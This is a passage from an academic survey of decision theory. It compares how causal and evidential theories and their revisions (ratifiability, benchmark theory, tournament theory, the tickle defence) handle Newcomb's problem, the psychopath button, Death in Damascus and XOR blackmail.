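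In other words, A still looks best if you assume you have decided on it. Jeffrey distinguished the decision from the act, so someone who has decided to take one box can still ask how they would do by taking both. Later causalists such as Paul Weirich and William Harper dropped this distinction and assumed the act itself rather than the decision.

Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem. Someone who has decided to take one box expects $990,000 from taking it and $991,000 from taking both, so they would want to change their mind, while someone who has decided to take both would not.

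An example from Schwarz shows why causalists adopted ratifiability. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a white box contains a million dollars, so standard CDT recommends opening it. But choosing it would reveal that a predictor has almost certainly put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. An agent who will have this information by the time they act ought to use it. Ratifiability may also help in deciding whether to gather evidence. Looking at free evidence can be a bad sign about something the agent can't affect, and both standard theories may then forbid looking. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) argues in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that a minimal ratificationist version of CDT fares better.

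Neither act is ratifiable in the button case. Given that you will press, refraining is better by 85, and given that you will refrain, pressing is better by 5. If rational acts must be ratifiable, you can't act rationally here. We could lift the requirement whenever no act meets it, but then pressing is as permissible as refraining. Wedgwood (2011), in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts that Death in Damascus may be a real paradox with no rational choice, but denies that the button case is one.

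The rule also can't use the fact that refraining fails by much less than pressing does. It asks only whether an act passes.

Randomising sometimes provides a ratifiable act where there was none. If the man can toss a coin to choose between the cities, and Death can't predict how it will land, he has no reason to regret tossing it. But Ahmed showed that this solution fails if the coin costs anything. If it costs 1, and the man is about to buy it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo is worth 500 and tossing the coin is worth 499. Buying the coin is therefore not ratifiable. Standard CDT never recommends buying it either, because at least one city is always worth 500 or more. Yet for a small fee, the coin would raise the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to a half.

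### Deliberating until the credences settle

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce treat the instability as a sign that the agent has stopped thinking too early. On their approach, the agent calculates each act's causal expected value, becomes slightly more confident that it will choose the act that looks better, updates its beliefs about the states, and recalculates. It stops when it has no further reason to adjust.

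Suppose you begin with a 50% credence that you will press the button. Pressing is then worth 5 − 90 × 0.5 = −40, so you become less confident that you will press. If you begin at 1%, pressing is worth +4.1 and you become more confident. Your credence settles at about 5.6%, where 5 − 90*c* = 0. At that point the chance that you are a psychopath is exactly 10%, and both acts are worth 0.

In Death in Damascus, the man ends up with a credence of 50% in going to each city. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing looks better by $1,000 at every step, so the agent ends up certain of taking both boxes.

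A problem may have several points at which deliberation can settle. Skyrms and Joyce think the right advice can depend on where the agent's deliberation begins. Arntzenius thinks the agent should be at one of the best settling points, and Schwarz also prefers to count only the best ones as acceptable.

A bigger difficulty is that a credence of 5.6% is not an act. Nor is it a decision to toss a weighted coin, since the agent may not have such a coin or may have to pay for it. Joyce responds by drawing on David Velleman's view that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. As Podgorski points out, this commits the theory to a disputed account of what decisions are. Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that the agent may regret whatever it ends up doing, but only Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality.

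Schwarz uses this picture to defend CDT against the button case. On his view, CDT recommends being undecided about the button and unsure whether you are a psychopath, rather than pressing. He gives the same reply on behalf of the CDT agent who faces two boxes at $1 each.

This seems right as a reply to the charge that CDT endorses pressing, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks refraining is the only sensible choice. If agents who reason this way have accurate credences, about one in eighteen will press, and the group will average roughly −4.7 each when all of them could have had 0. A similar problem arises if we give the man in the Damascus story a reason to prefer one city. Suppose being in Aleppo, where his family lives, is worth an extra 100 to him whether he lives or dies. With a perfect predictor, his credence settles at 55% for Aleppo and 45% for Damascus, although he should expect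 to die in either city and would much rather die at home. Deliberation will also never lead him to pay 1 for the coin.

### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood wanted a theory that recommends refraining. The title of his paper refers to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes that the trouble had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that people can decide only what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood takes the "time" to be the state. Agents can't choose which state they are in, so their decision should depend on how the available acts compare within each state, not on whether one state is nicer than another.

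So the theory first sets a benchmark *b*(S) for each state, which is the average utility of the available acts in that state. It then scores an act by how far it should expect to be above or below the benchmark:

score of A = P(S₁ | A) × [u(A, S₁) − *b*(S₁)] + P(S₂ | A) × [u(A, S₂) − *b*(S₂)] + …

Wedgwood uses the same probabilities as EDT and defends them by comparing choices with beliefs. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true, and your evidence may support it, but it would be false if you believed it. So when you decide whether to believe a claim, you should consider how probable it is on the assumption that you believe it. He thinks that when you decide whether to do something, you should likewise consider how probable each state of the world is on the assumption that you do it.

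For the button, the benchmark is −45 if you are a psychopath and +5 if you are not.

- Pressing: 0.95 × (−45) + 0.05 × 5 = −42.5
- Refraining: 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × (−5) = −2.5

Refraining still falls slightly below its benchmark, but it scores much better than pressing. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays $500 less than the benchmark in both states and two-boxing pays $500 more, so their scores are −500 and +500 however accurate the predictor is.

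Benchmark theory doesn't always agree with EDT in unstable cases. In Wedgwood's example, a predictor who expects you to take the left box puts $100 in it and $120 in the right one. If she expects you to take the right box, she puts $500 in it and $1,000 in the left one. If she is reliable, people who take the left box leave with $100 and people who take the right box leave with $500, so EDT recommends the right box. Benchmark theory recommends the left box, because when she predicts correctly, taking it gets you only $20 less than the other box would have, while taking the right box gets you $500 less. Wedgwood finds this acceptable but reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not.

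It is also unclear why the benchmark should be the average. If we scored each act by how much better it does than the *worst* act in each state, pressing would score 0.5 and refraining 4.5. If pressing and psychopathy were perfectly correlated, both acts would score 0. Wedgwood chose the average to avoid such ties.

Benchmark theory's main problem arises with more than two acts. Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, adds a third option to the button case. It is worth −210 if you are a psychopath and −10 if you are not, and choosing it is no evidence about whether you are one. This lowers the benchmark to −100 for psychopaths and 0 for everyone else. Pressing is now 10 above the benchmark in both states, so it scores +10. Refraining scores 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = +5. Benchmark theory therefore recommends pressing because of an option that no sensible person would consider.

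Wedgwood has two replies. The first is that a choice among three acts is a different situation from a choice between two, so the ranking of the first two need not stay the same. This is plausible in general, and Schwarz agrees, but he still thinks that *this* option shouldn't make a difference. Wedgwood's second reply is to exclude options that don't deserve to be taken seriously before setting the benchmark. These include any option that another one dominates, such as Schwarz's third option, which is worse than refraining in both states.

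R. A. Briggs (2010) objected that the added third option need not be dominated. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion state in which it is slightly better than the other two. Nothing then dominates it, so it is included in the average again, and the recommendation switches from refraining to pressing. A difference this small shouldn't determine whether you press a button that will probably kill you.

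Podgorski adds that EDT would take both boxes too if its defenders could remove dominated options at the start. Wedgwood can reply that removing them is in the spirit of his theory, which already rejects dominated options whenever there are only two options to choose from. But it doesn't always reject them when there are three. In another of Schwarz's examples, you and your twin each press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that you will both do the same.

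| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| You press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| You press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| You press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The benchmarks for the three columns are $40, $30 and $100. Given that your twin matches you, red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40. Without the exclusion rule, benchmark theory recommends the green button, which pays at most $55, over pressing neither, which is certain to pay $60. The rule prevents that particular mistake, but it seems to be an addition to the theory rather than a consequence of it.

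Briggs also showed that the problem extends beyond averages, by treating each act as a voter that ranks all the acts from its own point of view. Suppose a theory gives each act a single overall score. In the V tables above, it should presumably score A higher than B if A is at least as good in every column and better in some. It should also presumably decide between A and B using only their two columns, since an agent who does A or B won't be in the situation of someone who does C. No such theory can meet both conditions. EDT fails the first in Newcomb's problem, and benchmark theory fails it in the case of the green button. This doesn't trouble Wedgwood, who sees no reason to accept the first condition. He thinks what matters is how well each act does from its own point of view, not how many other points of view favour it. That view sits oddly with his wish to exclude dominated acts.

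### Graded ratifiability

David Barnett (2022) kept Jeffrey's test but replaced the pass mark with a degree. With two acts A and B, the degree to which A is ratifiable is

V(A | A) − V(B | A),

and the agent should choose the act with the higher degree. Pressing the button has a degree of −85 and refraining has a degree of −5, so refraining wins even though neither act is fully ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the degrees are −$1,000 for one-boxing and +$1,000 for two-boxing. With only two acts, these figures are always exactly twice the benchmark scores, so the theories agree.

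Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, reached a similar view. He thinks agents should heed the news that an act would make things worse and ignore its other news. Pruss (2025) also came up with the idea before learning that Barnett had published it, and gives a simple puzzle in its favour. Box A holds $60 if a predictor expected you to take box B, and $10 otherwise. Box B holds $50 if the predictor expected you to take A, and nothing otherwise. Neither choice is ratifiable. If A held $50 or nothing, the two boxes would be on a par, so the extra $10 in A should make it the better choice. Graded ratifiability also favours A, giving it a degree of −40 and B a degree of −60.

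The rule gives more controversial advice when both acts *are* ratifiable. Podgorski discusses a case of this kind from Robert Bassett's work:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take B | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Someone about to take B expects $1,001,000 and would be worse off switching. But B's degree is only +1,000, compared with +10,000 for A, so under the rule they should take A. This case fits an objection by Jack Spencer, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the rule can forbid an act that the agent is going to perform and that has the best prospects given what performing it reveals. Podgorski suggests a small amendment that permits both acts when both are ratifiable and compares degrees only when neither is. This seems like an improvement, and it doesn't change the answers to the button case or Newcomb's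 problem.

The amendment doesn't help with another variant of Schwarz's, in which pressing the psychopath button is worth +100 instead of +10 to someone who isn't a psychopath. With the same probabilities, pressing has a degree of −80.5 and refraining −90.5, so graded ratifiability now recommends pressing. Benchmark theory does too. But if the reason for refraining was that pressing would very probably kill you, that reason still applies when the prize is larger. Schwarz's criticism suggests that these theories get the original case right partly because Egan's +10 is so small.

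### Tournament theory

Barnett's degrees compare two acts at a time, and he did not turn them into a rule for longer menus. Podgorski does this by treating the choice as a sports tournament. Every act plays a match against every other act, and A defeats B if

V(A | A) − V(B | A) > V(B | B) − V(A | B).

The permissible acts are then those in the *top cycle*, the smallest group of acts whose members each defeat every act outside the group. If one act defeats all the others, it is the only permissible act.

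With two acts, this theory is equivalent to graded ratifiability, so the agent refrains from pressing the button and takes both boxes. Schwarz's terrible third option no longer matters, because refraining defeats it and still defeats pressing. The theory also recommends the coin in Death in Damascus. Compared with Aleppo, the coin has a margin of 499 − 500 = −1 and Aleppo has a margin of 0 − 499 = −499, so the coin wins. It defeats Damascus in the same way.

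Podgorski shows that, under the theory, adding an impermissible act never changes which of the others are permissible. An act that dominates all its rivals is always required, and a dominated act is never the only permissible one. The theory therefore avoids the worst results of benchmark theory without first removing any acts from consideration.

The theory can't prevent defeats from running in a circle. Podgorski illustrates this with a case from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, in which a perfect predictor has filled three crates.

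| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B defeats A, C defeats B, and A defeats C, so all three are permissible. Without crate C, A would be impermissible because B dominates it. Adding C therefore makes A permissible. Podgorski thinks this is tolerable in such a puzzling case, and it does look better than the ratificationist answer that the agent must choose C and get nothing.

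The red and green buttons make this drawback harder to accept. Pressing neither button defeats pressing green, by +20 to −60. But pressing green defeats pressing red, by −30 to −50, and pressing red defeats pressing neither, by −55 to −140. Tournament theory therefore permits pressing green, although the agent knows for certain that this has a worse payoff than pressing neither. It never *requires* such a choice, unlike benchmark theory without the exclusion rule, but a theory that began as a defence of dominance reasoning should probably forbid it. Podgorski leaves open which way of picking a tournament's winners is best, but the stricter ways don't help here. As he notes, they all produce a three-way tie when three acts defeat one another in a circle.

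### Stability and the sure-thing principle

Gallow proves that any plausible theory that gives stable advice must break a principle that orthodox CDT respects.

The *sure-thing principle* concerns an event E that the agent's choice doesn't influence. If options A and B are equally rational supposing E is false, the agent can ignore that possibility, and A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational supposing E is true. A weaker version applies only when A and B would lead to exactly the same outcome if E were false.

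The button case shows how a stable theory can violate even the weak version of the sure-thing principle. Suppose someone may have disconnected the button before you arrived. The chance that it is disconnected is 95% given that you press and zero given that you refrain, and the usual figures apply if it is connected. Both acts are worth 0 if the button is disconnected, and graded ratifiability recommends refraining if it is connected, so the principle implies that you should refrain. But the chance of a disconnected button raises pressing's degree of ratifiability from −85 to 0.05 × (−85) = −4.25, while refraining stays at −5. Graded ratifiability therefore recommends pressing, as do benchmark theory and tournament theory.

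Gallow's proof covers more than these three theories. He calls a theory *stable* if it gives a complete and transitive ranking of the acts using only the utility of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Such a theory doesn't use the agent's credences about what it will do, so its advice can't change with them. EDT is also stable in this sense.

He proves two results:

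1. No stable theory satisfies the sure-thing principle if it also treats known and expected amounts alike for risk-neutral agents, and counts as irrational any act whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every other act.
2. No stable theory satisfies the *weak* sure-thing principle if it also treats known and expected amounts alike for risk-neutral agents, and lets them delete such hopeless acts from the menu before choosing.

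The proof of the first result uses a game with two boxes. Whatever you choose, there is a 20% chance that box A holds $1 and box B is empty. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has put $1 in the box you won't choose. If the 20% event occurs, A is the rational choice. If it doesn't, the boxes are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. The sure-thing principle then implies that A is better overall.

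Given that you will take A, box A is worth $0.20 and box B $0.80. Given that you will take B, box A is worth $1 and box B nothing. Gallow shows that the sure-thing principle also lets us add a constant to both values in either pair, or multiply both by a positive number, without changing the ranking of the acts, because we can always mix in a state where every act pays the same. If we subtract 0.20 from each value in the first pair and divide by 0.60, box A is worth 0 and box B 1, which restores the symmetry. A and B must then be equally rational, which contradicts the earlier result.

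A causalist might try to escape the second result by keeping the hopeless acts among the options. Gallow gives an example of why anyone who wants stability should want to delete them. Door P pays $100, and door X loses $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected you to choose X, and nothing otherwise. If you are nearly certain that you will choose X, orthodox CDT recommends Q. But X is obviously a mistake, and if you don't choose X, Q pays nothing. If you ignored X, you would choose P.

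The theories that use deliberation also break the sure-thing principle. Arntzenius's version counts as stable, so the theorem applies to it directly. Skyrms's and Joyce's versions aren't stable, because their advice can depend on the agent's initial credences, but Gallow notes that they break the principle anyway.

Gallow concludes only that we must either accept instability or give up the principle. Giving it up is especially awkward for two-boxers, although their argument needs only dominance, which graded ratifiability and tournament theory still respect when there are two acts. A causalist who reasons state by state about Newcomb's boxes but won't do so about a disconnected button needs to explain the difference.

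### Which verdicts change

| | Psychopath button | Death in Damascus | The same, with a coin for a fee of 1 | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox CDT | Depends on credence | Depends on credence | Never buys the coin | Takes both |
| EDT | Refrains | Tie | Buys the coin | Takes one |
| Ratifiability | No ratifiable act | No ratifiable act | No ratifiable act | Takes both |
| Deliberation | Settles at 5.6% for pressing | Settles at 50% for each city | Settles at 50% for each city | Takes both |
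| Benchmark theory | Refrains | Tie | Buys the coin | Takes both |
| Graded ratifiability and tournament theory | Refrains | Tie | Buys the coin | Takes both |

The revised theories give different advice from orthodox CDT only when the choice is evidence about the state and no act dominates the others. Benchmark theory, graded ratifiability and tournament theory differ most from it, since they agree with EDT about the button and coin cases. When one of two acts dominates, all the revised theories agree with orthodox CDT, so their followers smoke in the smoking lesion problem, defect against a twin and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

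These revised theories may not even stop an agent from losing money to a seller who can predict it. When the two boxes are on sale at $1 each, someone about to buy one would do only 25 cents better by refusing, but someone about to refuse would do at least $1.25 better by buying. In tournament theory, buying either box therefore defeats refusing, so the agent buys one, as an orthodox CDT agent does, and indecision can't be the excuse.

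According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer (2024) argue that solutions to the instability problem are hard to reconcile with two-boxing. That would be a problem for these theories, which were meant to preserve two-boxing. Even if the argument fails, the theories don't help anyone who thinks that taking both boxes is CDT's real mistake.

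## Evidential theories revised by self-knowledge

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does no harm, but EDT seems to tell people to give it up. Some of EDT's defenders deny that it does, because they think agents who know their own minds already have the information about the lesion that smoking would provide. If they are right, EDT's formula can stay the same as long as the agent uses all of its evidence.

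### The tickle defence

The lesion must influence people's behaviour somehow, most obviously by giving them a craving, which they can notice before deciding whether to smoke. Philosophers call a noticeable sign of this kind a *tickle*, hence the name "tickle defence".

In an invented population of 1,600 people, half have the craving. As before, 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have cancer.

| | Smokers who get cancer | Abstainers who get cancer |
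|---|---|---|
| With the craving | 630 of 700 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Without the craving | 10 of 100 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Everyone | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

An agent who ignores the craving uses the bottom row and abstains. An agent who feels the craving should use the top row, where the rate is 90% for smokers and abstainers alike, so smoking is no further evidence of a bad outcome. EDT then values smoking at $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000 and abstaining at $100,000, so the agent smokes.

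Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument, which has four steps:

1. The lesion affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
2. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, those with the lesion are therefore no more likely to smoke.
3. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so the smokers in that group are no more likely to have the lesion.
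4. An agent who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing about the lesion from smoking.

Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, thought it would work even without a felt craving. He held that anything that influences a rational agent's choice must do so through beliefs and desires, so the defence needs only a full description of these (a "metatickle"). He also applied this to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor presumably relies on something in the agent's mind that also produces the choice. An agent who knows their own mind should then treat the box's contents as independent of the choice, so an agent following EDT takes both boxes.

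The first step fails if the lesion changes how people reason, for example by turning them into followers of EDT. Eells assumed it wouldn't. The last step requires a great deal of self-knowledge, and Lewis objected that a decision theory should also advise people who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that everyone is in this position to some extent, since we identify our own credences and utilities imperfectly.

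Roughly accurate self-knowledge isn't enough to stop EDT from abstaining when the stakes are this uneven. If self-knowledge removed 99% of the original 60-point difference in cancer rates, 0.6 of a point would remain, still six times the difference needed to make EDT abstain.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT but accept the tickle defence in the smoking case. They add that the case is unfair to EDT because, if everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking and the lesion would not be correlated, so the statistics must come from people who decide in some other way. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

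### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Eells said little about how an agent acquires the necessary self-knowledge. Skyrms tried to explain this with a model of deliberation, and found that EDT didn't reliably end up agreeing with CDT.

With a 99% accurate predictor, the probability of a full box given one-boxing starts out 0.98 higher than its probability given two-boxing. Two-boxing brings an extra $1,000, so EDT prefers it once this gap falls below 0.001. In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better, and the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

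An undecided agent therefore starts to favour one box. As its confidence grows, the gap shrinks, and when the gap reaches 0.001 the two acts have equal value and deliberation stops. If *c* is the agent's credence in two-boxing, and the gap is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*) and equals 0.98 when *c* is one half, deliberation stops when *c* is about 0.026%. Only an agent who starts almost certain of taking both boxes ends up certain of it.

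Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption. The gap now shrinks as the agent learns more about its own attitudes, whether or not it is close to a decision. Huttegger assumes that the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other and stay equal once they meet. The agent still becomes more confident of the better-looking act, and nothing else affects its deliberation. With illustrative figures, the process looks like this:

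| Chance of a full box given one-boxing | Chance of a full box given two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 60% | 40% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 50.04% | 49.96% | $500,400 | $500,600 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The agent may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but then becomes certain of two-boxing. Huttegger argues that it shouldn't stop deliberating when the acts tie, as Skyrms's agent does, because a remaining correlation means there may be more to learn. The final 50% is not essential to the model, since in another version the agent ends up certain that the box is empty whatever it does.

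The model shows that EDT can reach two-boxing by a coherent process, but this depends mostly on the assumption that the gap closes. Huttegger doesn't claim that it always does. Deliberation may cycle, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. The result applies to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse. Other agents may still take one box.

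### Khan's extension to Death in Damascus

Khan applies the same model to a version of Death in Damascus with a small penalty for travelling. Tereza is in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

Under EDT without deliberation, she should stay, since she will probably meet Death in either city and staying saves the fare. Under deliberational CDT, she remains undecided, with a credence slightly below 50% that she will flee. Khan asks whether Huttegger's evidentialist would arrive at the same point.

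Let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and *y* the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10*x* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*y*, so the two are equal when *x* + *y* = 0.9. If Death is 99% accurate, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.99. Their sum is 1, which is more than 0.9, so staying looks better.

Khan thinks the most natural way for self-knowledge to bring *x* and *y* together is for them to meet at their average, which leaves their sum unchanged. Both then end at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. If she had started with *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.8, the sum would have been 0.81 and she would have become certain that she would flee. EDT agrees with deliberational CDT only if the two probabilities converge in some other way and meet at exactly the right moment, which Khan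 calls a forced reconciliation.

This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem because the two acts have equal expected value when the *difference* between the two probabilities is 0.001, and any process that reduces that difference to zero has to pass through that point.

Tereza's final beliefs are also odd. She now thinks she has an even chance of surviving, although 99% of people who reason their way to staying will meet Death in Damascus. Self-knowledge was meant to add to her evidence, but in this version of the model it leads her to disregard how accurate Death's predictions are.

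### What would be left of EDT

Even if self-knowledge fully reconciled EDT with CDT, the result would have drawbacks. An EDT agent that takes both boxes loses the million, so EDT's defenders could no longer argue that its agents end up richer than two-boxers. Many people also want a theory that recommends both smoking and taking one box, and this version of EDT would not. It would still have the advantage of reaching CDT's answers more simply, without needing beliefs about causes.

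An evidentialist can try to accept the tickle defence for the lesion and reject it for the predictor, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. The lesion produces a craving before deliberation starts, while a predictor that runs a copy of the agent can also forecast what deliberation will add. Agents who notice their desires at the start therefore don't learn everything that such a predictor knows. But an evidentialist who gives this reply concedes that self-knowledge sometimes leaves the correlation in place, and so has to defend EDT's advice in those cases directly.

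In *Egan and Agents*, Dohrn proposes a different revision. When EDT would mislead the agent about a feature that its choice doesn't influence, the agent should pretend that the feature is equally likely whatever it does. Dohrn intends this to permit harmless pleasures in medical cases like the smoking lesion while still advising against pressing the psychopath button. But the agent has to know which features its choice doesn't influence, so the revised theory, unlike EDT, depends on causal beliefs.

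Self-knowledge can also make EDT's advice worse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. Anyone the ray affects must pay $1,000 for a check-up. An EDT agent that is almost certain it will take the $1 believes that it would take the $100 only if a ray had hit it. Taking the $100 is then worth −$900, so the agent takes the $1, as it predicted.

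### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, designed a harder case for EDT, now known as XOR blackmail. "XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

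- the house has no termites and she will pay;
- the house has termites and she will refuse.

The letter explains all this. Given that she has received it, paying means that the house is sound and she loses $1,000, while refusing means that it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, whereas CDT recommends refusing because paying won't remove any termites.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
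|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is 1%, the agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average and the agent who would refuse loses $10,000. The difference is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version, where a researcher with access to a trading program's source code demands $100 million. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A program that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average, and one that would pay loses $100.2 million.

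EDT still recommends paying when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose he is right only 60% of the time and the chance of termites is again 1%. Once the letter arrives, the probability of termites is about 1.5% if the agent refuses and 0.7% if she pays. Under EDT, that difference is worth about $8,200, which is more than the $1,000 she would pay.

Evidentialists can reply that, among people who get the letter, those who pay end up far richer. They do because the predictor sends the letter to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when theirs are infested. Among everyone with the same chance of termites, payers do worse. An evidentialist who defends one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers are richer on average among everyone who plays Newcomb's game should therefore be uneasy about paying.

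Another reply is that an EDT agent wouldn't stay vulnerable for long. Oesterheld writes in *Naturalized induction* that EDT recommends that an agent immediately modify herself to be updateless, which means following the plan that looked best before the evidence came in. With a 1% chance of termites, becoming someone who refuses to pay would save her $990 on average, so she would do it before any letter arrived. This helps only if she can make the change in time, and EDT still gives the same advice to an agent who already has the letter.

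Yudkowsky and Soares say that self-knowledge wouldn't help her, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows that she will. They say that ratifiability wouldn't help either, but this seems wrong on the definition given earlier. If she has decided to pay, the letter means that the house is sound, and refusing would save her $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, the house has termites, and paying would only add to her losses. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable act. Huttegger's kind of deliberation would also lead her to refuse, provided she came to regard the termites as independent of her choice. But either method would make her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who wants the million can't use them against the blackmailer.

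### Whether EDT manages the news

Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for the charge, since other theories recommend one-boxing for reasons unrelated to news. They think XOR blackmail is better evidence, and offer a case of their own that doesn't need an exotic predictor.

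Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. In each round, the light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory. John is sure he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

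Paying can't affect the coin, but it affects how often people see red. Suppose 200 prisoners go through this, 100 after heads and 100 after tails.

| | Red lights seen after heads | Red lights seen after tails | Share seen after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

A red light is weaker evidence of torture given that John pays, because he may have rigged it himself in the first round. His credence that the captors will torture him is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, although the captors torture 100 of the 200 prisoners in either case.

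Some philosophers would reject these figures because they think that not knowing which round it is shouldn't affect John's credence about the coin. On their view, the probability of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by having a second coin decide which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and all the main views give 86.7% and 90%.

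The wealth argument counts against EDT in this case, since people who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't and end up a dollar or two poorer. Paying to keep the contents of Newcomb's box secret at least prevents a later choice that the agent now thinks would be a mistake, but no later choice depends on John's payment except whether to pay again. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would probably stop him from paying, but they reject such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option.

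Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, disputes what the charge means. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he distinguishes several senses in which a theory might resemble an ostrich with its head in the sand. All the standard theories fit the description in some of these senses, and not even EDT fits it in others. He would reserve the label for theories that recommend manipulating one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that things really are wonderful. Dohrn turns the comparison against CDT, under which someone about to press the psychopath button should ignore what pressing it would reveal.

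Isaacs and Levinstein accept Ahmed's point about the pill but think John's payment is foolish whatever we call it. They compare it to a company that warns people the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false alarms at random. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false alarms for their own sake, since the customer would have just as many migraines. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid the fee in the past, because the warning might then be false. John is in the same position when he sees the red light, and EDT recommends that he pay now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

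## Theories that change what the agent treats as fixed

An agent following CDT holds fixed whatever its act doesn't cause and chooses the act that does best given those facts. In the causal diagram for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the act to the money and another from the prediction to the money, but no arrow connects the act and the prediction. With the prediction held fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing.

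Several philosophers accept much of this picture but think CDT holds the wrong things fixed. A theorist can get almost any verdict by changing what the agent treats as fixed, so each change needs a reason that doesn't depend on wanting a particular verdict.

### The decision as a cause of the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades, but came to think that two-boxers sound self-pitying when they complain that irrationality is rewarded. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He thinks the usual causal diagram leaves out the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. In his diagram, the decision situation causes both the act and the prediction, so deciding on one box has the higher expected payoff without backward causation.

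Ellery Eells had drawn a slightly different diagram for his tickle defence. In it, some unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision situation, and the decision situation influences only the act. An agent who knows their own mind therefore takes both boxes. So Eells and Spohn disagree about whether an arrow runs from the decision situation to the prediction.

Spohn uses two versions of the smoking story to show why the arrow matters. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with CDT that you should smoke. But suppose the desire itself causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person would then try not to have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

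Spohn also uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you needn't drink it to keep the money. By tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't form the intention tonight. Spohn replies that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider. On his view, a decision made before midnight causes both the scan result and the drinking, and it is worth making.

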